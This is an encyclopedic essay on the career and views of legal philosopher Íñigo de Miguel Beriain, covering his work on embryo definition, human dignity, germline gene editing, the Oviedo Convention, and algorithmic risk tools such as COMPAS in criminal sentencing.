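# Íñigo de Miguel Beriain: career and views of a legal philosopher, from biolaw to AI

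## Education, posts and the research group in Bilbao

Íñigo de Miguel Beriain is a Spanish legal philosopher in the Department of Public Law at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU). He became known for writing on embryos, cloning and gene editing, and since about 2017 he has also written on algorithms, data protection and artificial intelligence. Since 2018 he has held a research professorship from Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science, which recruits researchers and places them in Basque institutions. Ikerbasque's profile page, *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, lists his research line as bioethics, with law and legal philosophy "in Artificial Intelligence and Life Sciences".

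His home field is biolaw, the law of medicine, genetics and biotechnology, studied together with its ethics. The subject is young in Spain. *Carlos María Romeo Casabona* (Nicolás Jiménez, 2016) recounts that Spanish medical law hardly went beyond malpractice until the end of the 1960s, and that little changed before the mid-1980s. Assisted reproduction probably did the most to interest lawyers in the field. Pilar Nicolás Jiménez is a jurist in De Miguel's research group, and her paper profiles Romeo Casabona, the criminal lawyer who built the group.

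De Miguel's work on AI was close to his earlier specialism, genetics law. Romeo Casabona already counted the protection of health and genetic data as part of biolaw, according to *Carlos Maria Romeo Casabona*, a short biography from the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists (EAHP). De Miguel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) lists a state-funded project on the legal aspects of using clinical data in bulk, on which he worked under Nicolás Jiménez from 2016 to 2018. It also lists a film screening and debate on the ethics and law of AI that he organised at his faculty in November 2017, and a seminar on automated decisions in clinical practice that he gave in Barcelona in May 2018. He continued to write about genetics and related subjects. For 2024, science.eus' *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain* lists papers on the legal definition of the embryo and on the price of treatments using CRISPR, the gene-editing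 technique, as well as a chapter on AI in forensic work.

### Training

De Miguel Beriain took a degree in economics and business at the University of Navarra in 1995 and a law degree in 1997 from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, then practised law at a firm in Vitoria until 1999. The information on these early years comes from his own CV. Its cover is dated 12 September 2018, but it lists talks and a conference role from the summer of 2019, so he evidently kept adding to it without changing the date.

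The first bioethics entries on his CV date from 1999, while he was still in practice. That February he attended a meeting in Madrid on the identity and status of the human embryo, and in December he gave a paper there on ethical criteria for medical research. He held a UNED doctoral grant from January 2000 to the end of 2003. It included a research year in Pisa, from September 2002 to July 2003, where he also taught legal philosophy and biotechnology.

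The University of the Basque Country's staff page, *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain*, lists his three doctorates and their supervisors. Rafael Junquera de Estéfani supervised the first, a 2003 law doctorate from UNED on the embryo and biotechnology. The Granada publisher Comares published the thesis as a 472-page book the next year. De Miguel afterwards taught on UNED's biolaw courses for years and co-supervised two doctoral theses there with Junquera.

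His doctorate in philosophy took longer. In 2004–2005 he took doctoral courses in philosophy at UPV/EHU and in economics and medieval history at UNED, but he went on to write a thesis only in philosophy. Antonio Casado da Rocha and Txetxu Ausín Díez supervised it, and its title translates as "Human dignity beyond anthropocentrism", where anthropocentrism is the view that puts human beings at the centre of moral concern. De Miguel had already worked under Casado da Rocha from 2009 to 2011, on a project about autonomy and bioethics. His third doctorate, also from UPV/EHU, followed in 2021. Begoña Sanz Echevarría supervised the thesis, which examines the ethical and social impact of new technologies on biomedical practice. He already held a permanent professorship when he wrote it.

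Ikerbasque dates the second of these degrees, the philosophy doctorate, to 2017. The University of the Basque Country, which awarded it, dates it to 2014, and De Miguel gives the exact date as 23 September 2014. The earlier year is better supported. Ikerbasque's profile also omits the 2021 doctorate, perhaps because it was written around the time of his appointment in 2018, but that would not explain the wrong year.

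### The Chair in Law and the Human Genome

In October 2004 De Miguel moved to Bilbao on a postdoctoral grant from the Basque Government to join the Chair in Law and the Human Genome, a research group with its own journal, book series and annual congress. The BBV bank's foundation, the provincial government of Bizkaia and the University of Deusto set it up in 1993, and UPV/EHU joined in 1997. According to Nicolás Jiménez, its purpose is to study rigorously, across disciplines, what advances in molecular biology mean for the law, and to share the results beyond the university.

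Carlos María Romeo Casabona, who had doctorates in law (1980) and medicine (1991), directed the group from the start. *Carlos María Romeo Casabona* (Sola Reche and Urruela Mora, 2025), an obituary by two former colleagues, traces his career. In 1978 he published a report on organ transplants that helped bring presumed consent into the Spanish transplant law of 1979, under which a dead person counts as a donor unless they had objected. In the late 1980s he won a prize for a book on computing and legal certainty, and he later helped put Spain's first genetic manipulation offences into the criminal code of 1995. By the time De Miguel joined the group, Romeo Casabona had been thinking about computers for almost two decades, and the EAHP biography lists AI systems and legal responsibility among his later interests.

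Romeo Casabona also set out a method in *Los genes y sus leyes* ("Genes and their laws", 2002). In Nicolás Jiménez's summary, the lawyer starts from the scientific facts, including both existing and reasonably foreseeable applications. The lawyer then considers the judgements already made in the ethical debate, to inform the law, and after that turns to human rights theory and constitutional principles. Romeo Casabona thought society may have to construct new values when inherited ones do not fit a new case at all. His example was organ transplantation, which forced a rethinking of what may be done with a body and of what death is.

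He saw that if new facts can call for new values, critics may suspect the lawyer of relativism, or of simply accommodating researchers and investors. The worst charge would be that bioethics had become a means of legitimising science. He replied that human rights remain the fixed point of reference, even though they develop, and that correct procedure is not enough, because people could follow a procedure scrupulously and still approve almost any practice. It is doubtful whether this reply works, since a standard that develops could also develop in the direction researchers want. De Miguel wrote about method himself in a 2011 chapter on interdisciplinary work in the law of science and technology, for a volume that Romeo Casabona edited.

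Romeo Casabona mentored De Miguel as head of the group, leader of several of its projects and frequent co-author, though he supervised none of De Miguel's three theses. They published together on UNESCO's bioethics declaration in 2006. In 2010, with Alena Pejcochova, they sent the European Commission a 554-page report on the law of preparedness for biological threats, and in 2014 they edited a book on synthetic biology and intellectual property. De Miguel also sat on the editorial committee of Romeo Casabona's *Enciclopedia de Bioderecho y Bioética* (2011), a reference work of about 200 entries and the first of its kind in Spanish. De Miguel wrote its entries on hybrids and chimeras and on the World Health Organization.

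### From short contracts to a permanent post

The grant ended in November 2006, and seven research contracts followed, the first six within just over three years. UPV/EHU employed him first, then Deusto for a few months in 2008, then UPV/EHU again, and for part of 2008 and 2009 the two universities each paid half. The seventh contract, full-time at UPV/EHU, lasted until June 2018. By de Miguel Beriain's dates, the sixth ended on 3 December 2009 and the seventh began on 4 December 2010. The seventh probably began in 2009 instead, because there would then be no break between the contracts, and he was running a project workshop and finishing the report for the Commission during the supposed gap.

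Although a legal philosopher, he worked in a group led by a criminal lawyer and taught criminal law at UPV/EHU in 2006–2007 and again from 2014 to 2018. He wrote the chapters on treason and on the illegal funding of political parties for Romeo Casabona's textbook. From 2008 to 2015 he also taught a course on economic cybercrime, his longest contact with computing before he turned to AI. He was recognised mostly for his work in bioethics, with a research prize from the Grífols foundation in 2007 for a book on cloning and an award from the International Society of Bioethics and the parliament of Asturias in 2009. In June 2012 the national accreditation agency cleared him for the rank of *profesor titular*, a tenured university lectureship, but he remained on a research contract for six more years.

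His research stays abroad were short and took place in summer. He lists the Jagiellonian University in Kraków for 2015, 2016 and 2017, and the University of Trento for 2015. Ikerbasque also mentions both universities but gives no dates. His 2015 entries for Kraków and Trento have the same dates, 15 July to 31 August, so either he split the time between them or one entry is a copying error.

On 13 June 2018 he became Distinguished Researcher (*investigador distinguido*) at UPV/EHU and Ikerbasque Research Professor. The two titles seem to describe a single post, since he lists them on one line of his CV and the university uses the first as his staff category.

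The Basque Government created Ikerbasque in 2007 to attract researchers to the region and bring back those who had left. Its Research Professors are senior, independent researchers with permanent posts in Basque universities and centres. At the end of 2018 there were 153, of whom 80 were Spanish, according to Ikerbasque's *Relevant data*. UPV/EHU is the main host, with 106 of the foundation's 239 researchers of all grades that year, according to figures Ikerbasque published with its annual results.

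Applicants compete for these posts in open calls. In the latest call, Ikerbasque (2026) offered ten permanent contracts across all fields of research. Candidates need a letter of acceptance from the host institution, which pays 40% of the cost. Independent reviewers assess each application, and a committee of international scientists then weighs the candidate's research record, topic and recent publications, and fit with Basque research. The committee compares candidates with the average of that year's applicants and decides whether successful ones enter as Research Professors or as Research Associate Professors, the more junior grade.

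The terms were somewhat different when De Miguel joined. *SMARTBRAIN2, a programme to attract international experienced researchers to the Basque Country* sets out the conditions of the September 2017 call, the last to close before his appointment. That call also offered ten permanent contracts. Candidates needed a doctorate from before 2009, a condition his law degree met but his philosophy degree did not. Three quarters of them also had to have spent no more than twelve months living, working or studying in Spain during the previous three years. De Miguel had worked full-time in the Basque Country throughout that period, so if this was his call, he must have entered through the remaining quarter. The post gave him security and independence in a place where he had already spent nearly fourteen years.

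### After Romeo Casabona

Romeo Casabona died in Bilbao on 15 August 2024. Earlier that year he had defended a third doctorate, in history, and attended the congress for the Chair's thirtieth anniversary. The Comité de Bioética de España's *In Memoriam* (2024), published that September, described him as principal investigator of the Chair's research group and noted that he had served on Spain's national bioethics committee from 2008 to 2018.

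By then the handover was well under way. The programme of the *XXIX Congreso Internacional Derecho y Genoma Humano* (Red Cátedra de Derecho y Genoma Humano, 2023), a congress held fifteen months before the death, lists Nicolás Jiménez as the group's principal investigator and De Miguel as a researcher in it. The two directed the congress, and Romeo Casabona, already emeritus, closed it. The group had also taken a new official name, which refers to the social and legal sciences applied to "new technosciences". The bioethics committee used the old name and probably the old division of posts too.

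The Chair survives as a network based at UPV/EHU, made up of people who once worked in it and are now spread across several universities and research centres. The sources differ slightly on who runs it. Law and the Human Genome Review's *About the Journal*, a page on the site of the network's journal, names De Miguel and Nicolás Jiménez as joint coordinators, and a later copy from 2026 has the same wording. Elsewhere only Nicolás Jiménez has the title. The front matter of the Red Cátedra de Derecho y Genoma Humano's *Revista de Derecho y Genoma Humano* (2024) lists her as Coordinator of the Network. She edited that issue with Emilio José Armaza Armaza of Deusto, while De Miguel sat on the editorial committee. The programme of the Red Cátedra de Derecho y Genoma Humano's *XXXI Congreso Internacional Derecho y Genoma Humano* (2025) also lists her as Coordinator, and lists De Miguel only as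 a co-director of the congress and an Ikerbasque Research Professor. She therefore appears to hold the formal office and share the work of leadership with De Miguel.

Guillermo Lazcoz Moratinos, a younger member of the group, thanks Nicolás Jiménez and De Miguel in the acknowledgements to *Decisiones automatizadas en el Reglamento General de Protección de Datos* (2026) for continuing Romeo Casabona's work, with respect for what he left and a determination to do it even better if they can. The book, about automated decisions under EU data protection law, grew out of the last thesis that Romeo Casabona supervised. De Miguel was one of the thesis examiners. In March 2026 De Miguel and Nicolás Jiménez again directed the annual congress, the *XXXII Congreso Internacional Derecho y Genoma Humano*, and devoted it to the EU regulation on sharing health data.

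## His arguments on embryos, human dignity and gene editing

Before he turned to AI, De Miguel Beriain wrote mainly about the legal definition of an embryo, the basis of human dignity, and whether heritable genetic changes should be allowed. He took up the embryo first; his CV lists a 2003 chapter whose title translates as "The need to redefine the human embryo", and he was still defending a new definition in 2024.

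### The legal concept of the embryo

For a long time lawyers could define an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Cloning by nuclear transfer challenged this definition in the 1990s. Researchers put the nucleus of an ordinary body cell into an egg without a nucleus of its own and prompt the egg to divide. Dolly the sheep came from such an egg. As De Miguel Beriain, Rueda and Villalba (2024) explain in *Re-defining the human embryo*, lawmakers then had to accept either that Dolly had never been an embryo or that the definition was too narrow.

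The matter became harder with reprogrammed stem cells, which scientists produce by returning adult cells to a state in which they can form any tissue of the body. In a 2013 article, De Miguel and Mianna Meskus wrote that the embryo-like features of these cells "defy legal and ethical boundaries". If the law protects cells because of what they could become, and a laboratory can change what a skin cell could become, the law must specify how much outside help a cell can receive and still count as an embryo.

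Courts have struggled with the same problem. In 2011, in a patent case between Oliver Brüstle and Greenpeace, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that any human egg that could begin to develop like an embryo counted as one. This included fertilised eggs, eggs with a transplanted nucleus, and parthenotes, which are eggs that researchers have stimulated to divide without sperm. In a later case the Court required an unfertilised egg to have "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being", not just the ability to begin developing.

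De Miguel Beriain and colleagues think the Court should have applied this test to fertilised eggs too. They argue that persons matter in law, and that embryos, foetuses and corpses matter only because of their link to a person who may exist or has existed. An embryo therefore matters in law because it can become a born human being. If that capacity is what counts, how the cells came about is irrelevant. Some fertilised eggs lack the capacity, for example because of mutations. They conclude that an embryo is a cell or group of cells with the inherent capacity to develop into a human being, and they call cells without that capacity an "embryoid".

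The definition differs in one respect from one that Nicolas Rivron and colleagues had proposed in the journal *Cell* the year before, which required only the potential to form a foetus. De Miguel and his co-authors reply that a foetus has little legal importance in itself and that the cells must be able to develop to birth. They would still give some protection to embryoids under separate rules, because embryoids may have symbolic value as early human life or some potential for sentience.

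A single test for what counts as an embryo would help scientists who work across borders, because Dutch law already relies on the capacity to grow into a human, while Spanish law distinguishes embryos from "pre-embryos". It would also clarify the status of failed nuclear transfers. But most of the argument depends on its first premise, so someone who believes that an embryo is more than a possible person and already has a claim of its own has no reason to accept the rest.

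The word "inherent" also has an odd consequence. The authors say that cells have the capacity if they could develop to birth in the right environment without any change to their biological programme, including their DNA. A fertilised egg with a lethal mutation would thus be an embryoid, and would become an embryo only if someone corrected the mutation.

Embryo models, structures that scientists grow from stem cells to imitate early embryos, now test this definition. De Miguel, Rueda and Villalba wrote about them in 2023 as a new venue for ethical research. Another of his papers, from 2024, which science.eus' *Publications de Iñigo de Miguel Beriain* lists under *Developmental Biology*, concerns how ethical rules for the models relate to the biological question of what they are. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, a paper on the 2021 guidelines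 of the international stem cell society, advises against treating the models as equivalent to embryos under most legislation, partly because they do not arise from fertilisation or nuclear transfer. Under De Miguel's definition, models that cannot reach birth are not embryos either, but a model that could reach birth would be an embryo whatever its origin. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, asks whether British embryo law should extend to models that scientists can no longer tell apart from embryos.

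It is difficult to establish which models have the capacity. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, argues that regulation by developmental potential involves uncertainty that nobody can remove. The decisive experiment would be to transfer a model to a womb, and *Embryoid research calls for reassessment of legal regulations* reports that some already want to ban this. De Miguel and his co-authors admit that inherent capacity is hard to determine, and mention that the Netherlands is revising its capacity-based definition partly for this reason. This is a serious weakness in a proposal whose main claimed advantage is legal certainty.

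### Dignity apart from species

De Miguel's second position concerns who has dignity. His 2017 article in the *BioLaw Journal*, whose title translates as "Human dignity? For a concept of dignity dissociated from the human species", continues the subject of his 2014 philosophy thesis on dignity. Both follow a decade of shorter pieces. In a 2008 chapter on Kant, he asked whether a being without autonomy can have dignity. He wrote about animal rights in 2009 and about the dignity of living beings with regard to plants in 2010.

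The opposing view is that human beings have dignity simply because they are human. International law tends to support this view. *Is selecting better than modifying?* quotes UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which says that the genome underlies the unity of the human family and the recognition of its members' dignity. The paper distinguishes two ways of tying dignity to the genome. One concerns an individual's worth in relation to their own genome, and the other concerns the integrity of the species.

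The best reason to separate dignity from species is that species is a biological category, and it is unclear why a biological category should decide moral worth. *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* makes this point about animals with human cells. It accepts that humans have moral status but questions whether they have it because of their species. De Miguel had written about such cases himself in his work on hybrids and chimeras, whose species may be unclear. Proposals to give AI legal personhood raise a related question about non-human beings.

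Defenders of the traditional view can answer that it protects every human being, including newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities. If dignity depends on an ability such as autonomy, some humans may lack dignity and some animals may have it. Philosophers call this the problem of marginal cases, and De Miguel published a response to it in 2010. Anyone who rejects species as the basis of dignity has to find another basis that leaves nobody out, which is much harder than criticizing the use of species.

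His view of dignity bears on gene editing. If dignity does not come from belonging to the human species, changing the species' genome is not in itself an attack on dignity.

### The argument in *EMBO Reports*

In October 2018 De Miguel published "Human dignity and gene editing" in *EMBO Reports*, a molecular biology journal. In the subtitle he calls appealing to dignity to oppose such editing "a logical fallacy". In *¿Modificar o no modificar el genoma de nuestra descendencia?* ("To modify or not to modify the genome of our offspring?", 2019), he makes this argument against a declaration by Spain's national bioethics committee and cites the earlier article. The committee had seen ethical problems in editing to cure, but it absolutely rejected editing to enhance, as contrary to dignity and equality.

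De Miguel considers two reasons why a gene edit might offend dignity, and argues that both would also apply to treating disease. If the genome is the basis of dignity, so that changing it alters our essence, then an edit that cures a disease offends as much as one that enhances. So does chemotherapy when it changes a patient's DNA as a side effect. If the offence lies in parents trying to determine their children's qualities, then parents who have a disease edited out commit it too, because health is a quality and they determine it without the child's consent.

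De Miguel argues that editing to save a life is no exception, because dignity is an absolute good that nobody may trade, even for life. We may not, for example, save people by enslaving them. So if editing violates dignity, it does so even when it saves the child. He concludes that either all deliberate edits violate dignity or the act of editing does not in itself violate it.

Raposo (2019) attacks the appeal to dignity differently from De Miguel, objecting in *Gene Editing, the Mystic Threat to Human Dignity* that nobody can condemn a practice for violating dignity without knowing what dignity means. De Miguel agrees that the word is confusing, but he intends his own argument to hold whatever dignity is.

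This argument works well against people who accept cures but reject enhancement because they think changing the genome is wrong in itself. "Logical fallacy" is still too strong, because someone who opposes every deliberate edit is consistent and can set chemotherapy aside on the grounds that the change it causes is unintended. De Miguel also accepts that parents might offend dignity by using a child as a means to their own ambitions. Whether an edit offends dignity would then depend on its purpose, and the committee's objection was also about purpose. They still disagree about which purposes are bad, and De Miguel holds that improving a child's health can never be one of them.

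Constam, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, responded in *Comment on "Human dignity and gene editing"* (2018). De Miguel's "Response by the Author" appeared online in *EMBO Reports* on 13 December 2018.

That same month, Saha, Hurlbut and Jasanoff (2018) answered his letter to another journal, *Trends in Biotechnology*, titled "We Must Not Avoid Germline Gene Editing to Preserve Social Values". In *Response to Beriain*, they object that his idea of dignity covers only individuals. They believe that dignity depends on social relations and norms, and that he wrongly reduces these to group interests that rank below the individual. Their objection also counts against his *EMBO Reports* argument. Both possible offences he considers there concern one child and its parents, and he does not consider whether widespread editing might change how people regard one another.

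The same disagreement came up in 2020 over disability. Felicity Boardman had warned in an editorial that a focus on the benefit to individual embryos overlooks wider changes in society and possible harm to people already living with genetic conditions. In *Gene editing and disabled people* (2020), De Miguel replied by invoking human dignity, this time in favour of editing. Boardman's response, *Letter to the editor. Gene editing and disabled people* (2020), attributes to him the claims that life without a disability is preferable to life with one, and that it would be wrong to make people suffer in order to preserve disability in society. His appeal to dignity is hard to reconcile with his article of the year before, which offered two options, one of them that dignity is not involved at all when the good at stake is health. *Does human genome editing reinforce or violate human dignity?* (2019)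 had already noted that people also appeal to dignity in support of editing, because it might improve the well-being of future generations.

### What Article 13 forbids

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, allows doctors and researchers to try to change the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. They also must not aim "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

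Most readers take this as a ban on germline editing. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, describes the article as prohibiting intentional germline procedures. According to *Germline engineering and human rights*, it rules out changes that would affect descendants, even where the aim is to prevent a lethal disease. Both sides of a 2017 debate also assumed that the ban existed. Sykora and Caplan urged the Council of Europe not to reaffirm it, and Baylis and Ikemoto defended it against them in *The Council of Europe and the prohibition on human germline genome editing*.

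In *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention*, Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez (2019) reject the common belief that the Convention bans all such editing. They rely on the Convention as a whole, its Explanatory Report and its history. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. They argue that Article 13 does not forbid editing for basic research but does forbid clinical use on embryos that doctors will transfer to a womb. They recommend revising the clause to match what they see as its original intention.

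The wording of Article 13 partly supports their reading. An embryo that never leaves the laboratory will have no descendants, so a researcher who edits it cannot be aiming to change its descendants' genome. But the article also requires a preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, which basic research does not obviously have. Their reading works best if Article 13 was never meant to cover such research, and they need the drafting history to show that.

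They agree with the usual reading that the European convention bans the creation of edited babies. Biopolitical Times' *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* accuses advocates of the technology of ignoring or playing down this ban, which binds 29 countries. The accusation would be fair against the 2019 article's title but not against its conclusion. Others find the ban less clear. *Heritable human genome editing*, a 2024 study, considers none of the relevant international instruments clear, and Bernardo Álvarez argues in *Human germline genome editing* that some interventions do not modify the genome of descendants as such.

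De Miguel wanted Article 13 revised, but in June 2021 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee decided that the conditions for changing it were not met, according to conclusions reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. The committee agreed, however, that clarifications were needed.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana. When they were embryos, he had altered a single gene, CCR5, to make them more resistant to HIV. De Miguel published a first comment on 27 November, calling the moment a time of frustration and reflection.

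In his 2019 article on the Spanish committee's declaration, De Miguel Beriain condemns He Jiankui's experiment without reservation, because nobody could guarantee that the change would not disturb other genes and harm the girls or their future children. De Miguel Beriain also agrees with the committee that no private individual may make such a decision outside scientific review and in breach of Chinese and international rules. In his view, He Jiankui became one of the scientists who will cross any ethical barrier to serve their own interests.

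None of this commits De Miguel to a permanent ban. Danger is a reason to wait until a technique passes strict tests, but it stops being a reason if the technique becomes safe enough for the benefit it offers. One can condemn a doctor for giving patients an untested drug without thinking that nobody should ever take it. De Miguel Beriain and Armaza Armaza (2018) had already rejected the principled objections, finding no good reason to oppose the technique in arguments about risk, futility, the integrity of the genome or eugenics.

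The case was still difficult for him because the twins had no disease to cure. De Miguel accepts that the edit was an enhancement but defends its aim. He argues that intelligence is a positional good, because if some children get more of it, others fall behind in the competition for good jobs, and that the rich would probably get it first. He considers health an absolute good, because a child with a stronger immune system takes nothing from other children and may even free medical resources for them. He compares such an edit to a vaccine. He recognises that Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who supports enhancement more broadly, would not accept drawing the line at intelligence.

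De Miguel rejects the argument that editing genes for health is a slippery slope to eugenics. He argues that if the slide is inevitable after the first step, a ban is pointless because that step has already happened, and if it is not inevitable, the argument is false. This misses the usual worry, which is about what happens once the law approves editing. The step that has already happened was an experiment that almost everyone condemned, not a legal approval.

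He adds that the law can separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones if lawmakers have the courage. Yet elsewhere in the article he says that a general ban would be unworkable, because the technique is cheap and easy to obtain and a ban would create a black market. If so, a ban on editing for intelligence should fail for the same reasons. He does not explain why a ban on some uses would work when a general ban would not.

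The Spanish committee also claimed a clear international consensus against germline therapy, on ethical grounds as well as safety. De Miguel replied that its evidence dated from 1997. He pointed to a 2017 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which would allow editing for serious diseases under strict conditions, and to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain, which did not limit editing to therapy. He called the American position reasonable and balanced, though by October 2019 he was questioning one of its conditions. *Is the 'serious' factor in germline modification really relevant?* (De Miguel Beriain, 2019) discusses whether editing should be reserved for serious diseases.

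These reports show that there was no consensus against editing, but they do not establish a consensus for it, and the international summit of 2015 had asked for broad social agreement before any clinical use. Hasson and Darnovsky (2018), in *Gene-edited babies*, insisted that the public had yet to decide whether to go ahead with reproductive editing at all, and that one scientist could not decide for everyone. De Miguel also wanted a public debate and thought that scientists and expert committees should not decide alone. But he wanted basic research to move quickly in the meantime, and he expected the objections to clinical use for health to disappear as the risks did. His critics thought that even if the technique were safe, it would still be an open question whether anyone should use it.

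## His turn to algorithms, data protection and AI law

De Miguel Beriain came to AI through health data. He was still writing mostly about embryos and gene editing when he joined Nicolás Jiménez's clinical data project, which had funding from the Spanish economy ministry, and when he held the 2017 faculty debate on AI after a screening of the film *Drone*. He had published a book on *The Matrix* in 2004, for a series on cinema and law, but the first article on his CV to deal with a predictive algorithm dates from March 2018.

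In the same year he and nine co-authors, among them Nicolás Jiménez, published an article on research biobanks, which store human samples and data. It discussed how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect that May, would affect biobanks in Mediterranean and Eastern European countries. This work on genetics was closely related to the study of algorithms, because both raise the question of who may reuse a patient's data, and for what. By November 2018 he was deputy coordinator of PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of data in information technology. In August 2019 he chaired a forum on ethics and human rights at a conference on smart information systems.

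### The *Loomis* ruling

The March 2018 article was about an American criminal case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in a Wisconsin court in May 2013, according to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*. The sentencing judge had a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Its developer says it uses a 137-question survey and the person's public criminal record. The judge told Loomis that the tool had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

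Loomis argued that this violated due process, the fair procedure the state owes people before it takes away their liberty. The company kept its method a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. COMPAS also describes groups of offenders, whereas he had a right to a sentence based on his own case. Finally, he objected that the tool took his gender into account. The trial court rejected his motion, and on 13 July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin also ruled against him.

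According to the summary that the Wisconsin Legislature prints with its statutes, the ruling allows a court to consider a COMPAS score if it does so "with an awareness of the limitations and cautions" in the opinion. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, quotes those cautions. Judges must know that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors, and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. They must also know that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The score also may not be the determinative factor in the sentence.

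### His objections

In de Miguel Beriain's reading of the decision, the Court accepted that defendants could go without an adequate explanation of the algorithm because they had other protections: the tools were accurate, and judges could understand how the tools might malfunction. He finds contradictions and misunderstandings in this reasoning and concludes that courts should use open-source algorithms, at least in sentencing.

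He returned to the case with Miren Josune Pérez Estrada, a specialist in procedural law at his university. In *La inteligencia artificial en el proceso penal español* ("Artificial intelligence in Spanish criminal procedure", 2019), they ask whether Spain could admit such a tool, given the constitutional right to a trial "with all the guarantees".

They answer the first ground, accuracy, by arguing that nobody had independently verified COMPAS's predictions. The Court's cautions support them, because it is odd to rely on a tool's accuracy while warning judges that it has not been validated locally and may be unfair to minorities.

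The second ground was that judges can understand possible malfunctions. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada answer that an algorithm "predicts, but does not explain", and that even its programmers may struggle to say what it is doing and why. General warnings that some scores are wrong do little to help a judge tell whether a particular score is.

They then set out three ways in which such a tool could damage a trial:

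- The judge may lose impartiality. A biased tool passes its bias on to the judge, and a reliable one will probably lead the judge simply to agree with it.
- The parties may become unequal, if only the prosecution can use the tool.
- The defence may be unable to answer. The accused can formally dispute the result, but cannot rebut it without understanding how the tool reached it.

The last of these is the strongest. If COMPAS gave great weight to age at first arrest, for instance, a lawyer would need to know that to argue that it was misleading in Loomis's case. The point about impartiality is weaker, because any reliable evidence, such as a good DNA test, sways a judge without making the judge partial.

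The ruling has a reasonable defence. Loomis could check the information that went into the score, since it came from his own answers and his public record. The judge had other reasons for the sentence, and the score could not decide it alone. Judges also predict reoffending without software, using methods that nobody has validated. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada make a similar point about lie detection. They ask why a court should accept human judgement but refuse algorithms, when people spot lies about half the time, no better than chance, and algorithms seem to manage about 70%. They think a court should compare a new technique with the alternatives rather than demand perfect reliability.

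This defence does not easily provide a way to enforce the Court's main limit. A judge can list the score among several reasons, as Loomis's judge did, and nobody else can establish afterwards how much it affected the sentence, which the judge may not know either.

The 2019 article also overstates what the Court did. It says the Court endorsed COMPAS as sufficient evidence for decisions about prison, but the Court ruled that COMPAS could not be determinative in those decisions. It also attributes the trial judge's words at sentencing about high risk to the Supreme Court. The article expresses "indignation" at the ruling, which seems to rest partly on this confusion.

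Open-source code would solve one of the two problems they describe. Loomis could not examine COMPAS because a company kept it secret, and publishing the code would have ended that secrecy. But they also discuss a Stanford Hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within a year, using thousands of variables and trained on the records of about two million patients. A defence lawyer could have all the code for a model like that and still not know why it gave a particular answer. For sentencing, a simple model would therefore matter as much as an open one. Courts can also give the defence access to secret code without making it public. In *United States v. Ellis*, an American court ordered the company Cybergenetics to show the defence the code of its DNA software.

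*Loomis* remains important because few courts have ruled on the subject. Lu (2025) calls it a foundational framework, though one from a single state. Lu also cites reports that more than 60 American jurisdictions use risk tools before trial. In Spain, Martínez Garay's *Peligrosidad, algoritmos y due process* (2020) places the case in a wider shift from the old idea of a "dangerous" offender to risk assessment, which began in prisons and has spread to sentencing.

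De Miguel and Pérez Estrada see many reasons against such tools unless the law can regulate them to protect the rights at stake, but they do not want a ban. They think some of their objections have less force for prisoners already serving a sentence, for example in decisions about privileges, and leave that question for another study. The question needs further study, since a prisoner refused a privilege because of a secret score has much the same difficulty challenging it as Loomis had.

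### Algorithms as evidence

The same article considers AI as a source of evidence, a subject he returned to later. De Miguel Beriain and Pérez Estrada imagine an algorithm that indicates a killer is most likely a man of North African origin, in a village where only three people fit that description. Software might also be used to judge from gestures and words whether a witness is lying.

American courts have a standard test for new scientific evidence, known as *Daubert*. Judges consider whether anyone has tried the technique in real conditions, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether scientists accept it. Spain has no equivalent, so individual judges decide. The two authors add that courts cannot approve "AI" in general, because hundreds of different algorithms may address one problem. Each one needs independent validation, which should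 check for bias as well as error.

Reliability would still not be enough, because they expect AI evidence to be judged first on its science and then on whether it respects rights, as the P300 test was. They believe that test met resistance mainly because it conflicts with the right not to incriminate oneself, and less because of doubts about whether it works. The test records a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something. Investigators show a suspect the murder weapon, for example, and look for a sign of recognition.

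Their account of the technology is rough in places. They describe algorithms as finding "deterministic" correlations by a more or less random search, but the correlations are statistical and the training is not random. These errors make the tools sound stranger than they are, though they do not affect the legal argument much. Their account of inferred data is sounder. A model can work out someone's health, religion or ethnicity from other facts, so a system may use information that the person refused to disclose, perhaps without even the developer noticing.

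His later work in this area includes a 2023 chapter with Romeo Casabona, whose title translates as "Cybersecurity, cybercrime and artificial intelligence: pointing to the future". In it he returned to the subject of his old course on economic cybercrime. science.eus also lists a 2024 chapter, "Use of AI Tools for Forensic Purposes", which covers the ethical and legal questions from an EU perspective. It appeared in a Springer book about getting forensic inventions from the laboratory into use.

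### Predictions in the clinic

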